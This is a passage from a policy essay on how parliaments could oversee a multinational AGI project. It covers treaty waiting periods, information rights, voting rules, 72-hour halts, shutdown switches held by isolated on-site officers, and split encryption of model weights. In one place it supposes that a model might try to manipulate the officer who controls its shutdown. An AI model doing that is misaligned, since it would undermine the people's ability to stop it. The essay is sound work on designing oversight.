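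The bill has little chance in the present Congress, which has done little to regulate AI, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests adding rules on the government's own use of AI to the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass, because this is easier than passing a separate law. Members could add a provision for a directed vote in the same way.

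Congress could also choose who applies its instructions. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests basing appointments on those to the board that oversees American nuclear weapons facilities. It has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may belong to one party. If a board like this had decided whether the model passed its biological tests on day 8, the commerce secretary could not have settled the matter alone. Presidents would probably challenge a law that let such a board determine a diplomatic vote, so it would be safer for Congress to give the board authority over developers in the United States.

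Parliaments in the other founding countries therefore have a strong interest in an institution they cannot control. They could make their approval of the treaty conditional on an American law requiring congressional consent to the most serious decisions. Their best chance of getting such a law would be before the project started, while the United States still wanted their countries' money, researchers and chip-making equipment.

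### Terms for the treaty

Existing proposals focus more on parliaments' role in national AI policy than on their governments' votes in a joint project. *A democratic approach to global artificial intelligence AI safety* (2024) calls for international support for parliaments in overseeing AI governance. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* records activity in 68 countries, including reviews, resolutions and inquiries. Holding an inquiry into AI does not ensure that a parliament can influence a vote due in ten days.

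The treaty could guarantee a waiting period before the vote. Three weeks would cover the German approvals mentioned earlier, with a few days to spare. The period should begin only when national committees have the complete safety case, because otherwise managers could benefit from sending documents late. Until the vote, the project should use the model only for testing, so that it can't spend the three weeks using the model to build a successor.

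If every late change to a model restarted the parliamentary review period, developers would have a reason to leave flaws unfixed until after the vote. But without any restarts, the final model might differ from the one parliaments approved. The treaty could restart the period when developers add abilities or access to other systems, and allow one extra week when they only strengthen safeguards. Independent testers would have to decide which kind of change developers had made, because retraining a model to fix one problem can create others.

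Parliaments also need a right to information that the project's secrecy rules cannot override. The 2012 declaration on the eurozone rescue fund did not give them such a right. An AGI treaty could require the project to send safety cases and incident reports to one security-cleared committee in each member's parliament at the same time as to governments. This would avoid the chain of delays in the Medicare case, provided that the committees had staff who read the documents.

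The closest precedent is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of members of both houses of Congress, which oversaw the American nuclear programme. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes the committee's legal right to be "fully and currently informed" of everything the Atomic Energy Commission did. The committee could also act on what it learned by writing legislation. It closed in 1977, but the U.S. Code's *Information and assistance to Congressional committees* still requires the energy secretary and the nuclear regulator to keep the relevant committees "fully and currently informed".

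In Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004), a senior Republican Senate aide said that the joint committee "wasn't really that effective" and that a joint committee on intelligence would weaken oversight. The aide was defending the existing Senate committees against a reform, but the criticism has some merit. A few members with exclusive access to secrets may come to share the outlook of the agency they oversee, and colleagues without access cannot easily challenge them.

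More readers would also make leaks more likely. If nine countries each gave nine legislators access, and each of those 81 people had a 0.1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 8%. Committees should therefore receive the evidence about a model but never its weights, and the project could leave out details that would help build a weapon or steal the model. A leaked safety case could do serious harm, but far less than stolen weights could.

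For irreversible steps, the treaty should treat silence as refusal. Six founders would have to agree expressly before the project could release weights, amend the treaty or give a model wide control over its own development. A government whose parliament had not finished its scrutiny would not count towards the six. Ordinary spending and small updates could follow a lighter rule, under which only the votes cast would count once the waiting period was over. Intelsat similarly eased its voting rule for some decisions after 60 days without agreement.

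Shutdown needs the opposite presumption, making it quicker and easier to stop work than to resume it. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run if they suspected an extreme and imminent risk. More senior people would have to approve a longer pause, and restarting would need a new safety case and a supermajority of the board. In a multinational project, each founder could have the right to order a 72-hour halt without asking its parliament. After that, the project could resume only if six founders agreed, so any four could keep it closed. Their parliaments would have three days to start asking questions, and could require governments to get their approval before voting to restart.

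The available proposals conflict on how a switch would work. Forethought would give leaders in every founding country access to one. Hastings-Woodhouse would disconnect the data centres from outside networks for security, which rules out remote control. Under this proposal, the US president would give the order to a designated person on site, who would have no contact with the model in case it tried to manipulate them. A multinational version might station one such person from each founding country at every data centre. That would work only as long as the country hosting the centre let them do their job.

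### Rivals, hostages and disobedient governments

A country outside the project could gain on it during a three-week wait for parliaments. How much this matters depends on the size of the project's lead. Four consecutive waiting periods in a year would take 12 weeks, which would use up a one-month lead but not a one-year lead. A lead too small for a three-week wait is also too small for the pauses that are one of Forethought's main reasons for having the project.

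Much of the waiting could also overlap with testing that the developers need to do anyway. The treaty could let eight of the nine founders shorten the period when they had evidence of an immediate threat, and require them to publish their reasons within a year. Managers would often claim a threat, so this exception needs a high threshold. But the objection remains strong if a careless rival is close behind, because the delay might give it the lead.

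A parliament might also use its veto to get something unrelated, as Slovakia's opposition did when it traded its support for the eurozone rescue fund for an early election. A foreign power could also lobby or bribe the members of whichever parliament was easiest to influence. Requiring six of the nine founders to agree removes most of this danger, since no single parliament outside the United States could block a decision. Congress could still hold up a major decision for years, as it did with the IMF's quota reform, while other countries bore most of the harm.

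The right to order a halt is easier to abuse, because one government can use it alone. If a halt can last only 72 hours, a government can't extract much by threatening one, and the treaty could suspend the right of any founder that ordered two halts in a year without another founder's support. Even a three-day shutdown of a service that hospitals or power companies depended on could kill people. The right should therefore cover training and internal research first, and the project should have an older, well-tested model ready to replace any model it withdraws from customers.

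The most serious objection is that a government could ignore its parliament. The board would ordinarily count a vote that broke national law, and a court ruling months later could not recall a model's weights once they had been released. For irreversible steps, the treaty could let a country register that its yes vote requires its parliament's consent. The board would then count that vote only if it came with a certificate from the parliament's presiding officer. Registration would be optional, and other governments would not have to interpret the country's constitution.

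Encryption could reinforce the certificate. If the project divided the encrypted weights among the founders, as Forethought suggests, a country could split its own part between the government and an officer who answers to parliament. A minister who wanted to unlock a model would then need the officer's help as well as the right to vote. The project would also have to delete the decrypted copy after each approved purpose, or the officer's help would be needed only once.

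None of this would stop an American president who was prepared to seize the data centres along with a model already running. The allies, with their switches, and the officers on site might stop the president if they acted before soldiers arrived. Congress could refuse money and pass laws, but by then the president might have little need for its money or laws.
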